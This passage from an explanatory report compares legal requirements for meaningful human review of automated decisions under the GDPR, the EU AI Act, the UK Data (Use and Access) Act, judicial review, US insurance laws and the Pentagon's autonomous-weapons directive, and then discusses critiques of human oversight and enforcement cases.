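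The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including to Article 22. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to that article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 still applies.

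### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and emergency triage. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

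Article 14 also names automation bias, but it only requires suppliers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of it. The doctors in the Pakistani chatbot trial had taken a course on evaluating AI critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border control.

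Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Neither article mentions time. A court could reasonably treat time as part of "support", or decide that nobody can oversee a system effectively without opening the files.

Courts will have to wait to consider this because an amending law has delayed many of the high-risk duties. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before those duties were due to start, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* by the law firm Cooley. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated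 products such as machinery.

Even then, the Act will not cover purely military systems, or probably simple programs that follow rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's averaging, because they would probably not count as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR does include such programs, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, generally lets organisations make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations about it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

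A decision is solely automated under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define the phrase, but anyone deciding whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Section 80 doesn't mention the reviewer's time, competence or authority. Ministers can make regulations stating in which kinds of case human involvement counts as meaningful.

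The ICO opened a consultation on more detailed guidance in March 2026. Under the draft, according to another law firm's summary, Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a reviewer must examine every decision before it takes effect, have the power to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. Spot checks would not be enough, because they leave some people's cases unexamined. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow.

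Under the draft, if the invented agency examines 12 per cent of its cases properly and leaves the rest to the software, the other 88 per cent would be solely automated decisions. This creates a difficulty for the agency, but it doesn't justify going back to glancing at every case. In Britain the agency can usually call those decisions automated and provide the safeguards, while in the EU it would first need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

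British intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An approval button could provide that opportunity even if the person pressing it never read the file.

### Challenging a British official in court

People in Britain can also challenge a public body through judicial review, in which a court decides whether the body acted lawfully. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) identifies existing rules that could apply to an official who merely adopted a machine's output.

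The rule against fettering discretion requires an official who has a choice to actually make it. In the standard example, a case from 1970, the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. An official who always follows a risk score might be acting unlawfully for the same reason.

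Officials must also take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts, and must consider what the law makes relevant. An official who reads only the score may do neither. Using a score to make a kind of decision it wasn't designed for could also be unlawful, because the official would be relying on something irrelevant.

Courts had not yet applied these rules to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, and the bias is hard to prove. If an official ignored a payslip, the claimant can point to the payslip without showing why the official ignored it. But to show that officials defer to the software, the claimant needs data on how often they depart from it, which public bodies may not collect or publish.

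A court also cannot simply assume that officials defer to machines. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in all, on whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. In the third experiment, civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm, perhaps because of the recent childcare benefits scandal. In the second, however, participants relied more on a low prediction when the teacher had a Moroccan name.

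A person who wins a judicial review may get only a fresh decision. The official can often refuse the claim again, as long as she considers it properly this time.

### American laws on insurance denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific about the reviewer's work. It covers software, with or without AI, that health insurers use to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other health professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

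The law sets no minimum time for human review. California generally requires insurers to decide routine requests for care within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours, but a doctor with hundreds of requests could meet those deadlines by rushing. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, the average reported at Cigna, could not have considered the patient's medical history, but it would be harder to prove that a doctor who spent 90 seconds had broken the law.

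Other states have passed similar laws. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to review a denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Under Texas's SB 815, passed the same year, companies that review claims may not use automated systems to make a denial, even in part. State insurance laws generally don't reach health plans that employers fund themselves, so many American workers fall outside these laws.

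### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", though people often describe it as requiring one. It allows weapons that select and attack targets without further approval once someone has activated them.

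Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those for intercepting sudden missile attacks, are exempt.

The directive's time limits apply mainly to the weapon. An attack must stay within the period and area its commander intended, and if the weapon cannot keep to those limits, it must stop or seek further instructions. The directive sets no minimum time for a person to think, so "appropriate" can cover both missile defence and a strike planned for weeks, but it is difficult to show that anyone has fallen short of it. Military staff should check for later revisions before relying on the 2023 wording.

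The directive would probably not have required any particular check at Minab, because it governs weapons, not systems like Maven that recommend targets. The laws of war do require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. A commander can argue that further checks were not feasible because there was no time, but that argument is weak for a fixed building that had been in the database for years.

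### A reviewer with 43 seconds

Suppose a reviewer at the invented agency handles 500 of its 2,000 daily cases, which gives her 43 seconds for each. She has taken a training course and can override the software, but she approves 99 per cent of its decisions and typically changes five a day.

The 99 per cent agreement rate proves little by itself, and it may not show what happens to the people with most to lose. If the software refuses 50 of the 500 applicants and all five of the reviewer's changes overturn refusals, she reverses a tenth of the refusals. If her changes are spread evenly across all 500 decisions, she reverses about 1 per cent of the refusals.

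The 43 seconds are much stronger evidence. She could spend six minutes on each of the five cases she changes, but that would leave 40 seconds for each of the other 495. Here is how she might fare under each test, if it applied to her:

| Test | Would her review be enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Doubtful | Between 90 and 99 per cent of the software's refusals stand |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Unclear | She has training and authority, but may be unable to oversee the system effectively |
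| UK Act, with the ICO's draft guidance | Probably not in most cases | She cannot consider the relevant data every time |
| UK test for intelligence services | Yes | She has an opportunity to reject each decision |
| SB 1120, if she were a doctor denying care | Almost certainly not | She would have to consider each patient's history and circumstances |

If the agency's decisions failed the British test, they would count as automated decisions. They would not automatically be unlawful, but the agency would have to provide safeguards. The main danger is that the agency has classed them as human decisions and provided none.

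An agency that wants to defend its human review can use records from its own tests, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers caught. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but these logs may not show whether anyone read the file.

### Do these laws protect flawed systems?

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, thinks laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking expected of them. In Green's view, the promise of a human check still makes it easier for governments to adopt software that is too unreliable or controversial to justify on its own merits.

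The EDPS describes a case that fits this argument, although it involved a company's product for hospitals. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and its providers assumed that doctors would catch its mistakes. But many doctors did not have the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS also warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its errors.

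Green's claim about people is somewhat too general. The bail judges and the participants in the heart-sound experiment did badly, but child-welfare staff in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low. The objection is much stronger against a law that requires human review but no evidence that it works. Neither Article 26 of the AI Act nor section 80 of the UK Act requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

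Green proposes putting the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the plan. This would be slow and expensive, and a small agency might struggle to plant enough errors to measure precisely how many its reviewers catch. But even a rough test would expose a reviewer who catches almost none.

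In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people working with automated systems, such as reviewers, can absorb the blame when something goes wrong, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

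A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits this description. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a pedestrian. The EDPS notes that the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, and that investigators also faulted Uber for not doing enough to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given one person a monotonous monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

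The AI Act's duties fall mainly on organisations, which should make it harder to blame only the employee. A legal requirement for organisations to name the manager who sets the reviewers' workload would help more.

Another reply to Green is that people need someone to appeal to, even if reviewers are poor at monitoring software. Reviews of appeals can also be far more thorough. If the software refuses 200 applications a day and 5 per cent of those people appeal, the agency's four reviewers would share ten appeals a day and could spend 144 minutes on each. They could phone the claimant, ask for payslips and explain the result.

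Appeals do nothing for the other 190 people, so the agency still needs to test the system as a whole, as Green proposes.

### Enforcement so far

Victoria McClune's opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) complains that nobody explains exactly how to provide the human oversight the AI Act requires, or how to enforce it. The complaint is fair for the Act's duties on high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, but European courts and regulators have enforced the GDPR's rules on automated decisions for several years.

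In an April 2023 ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closest to judging the quality of a human review. Uber had removed several drivers from its app over suspected fraud and said staff had been involved in the decisions. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the removals as automated.

Regulators have more often penalised missing safeguards and explanations. In 2021 Italy's privacy regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no adequate way to obtain human intervention or contest the decisions of its algorithms. In 2025 Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to properly explain automated refusals of credit card applications.

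In Britain, the ICO has examined recruitment tools that employers described as only supporting human decisions. It found that humans often had no meaningful involvement in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also notes that organisations apply the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Employers may therefore be making automated decisions without providing the required safeguards, and many rejected applicants will not know that they could have asked for a person to review the decision.
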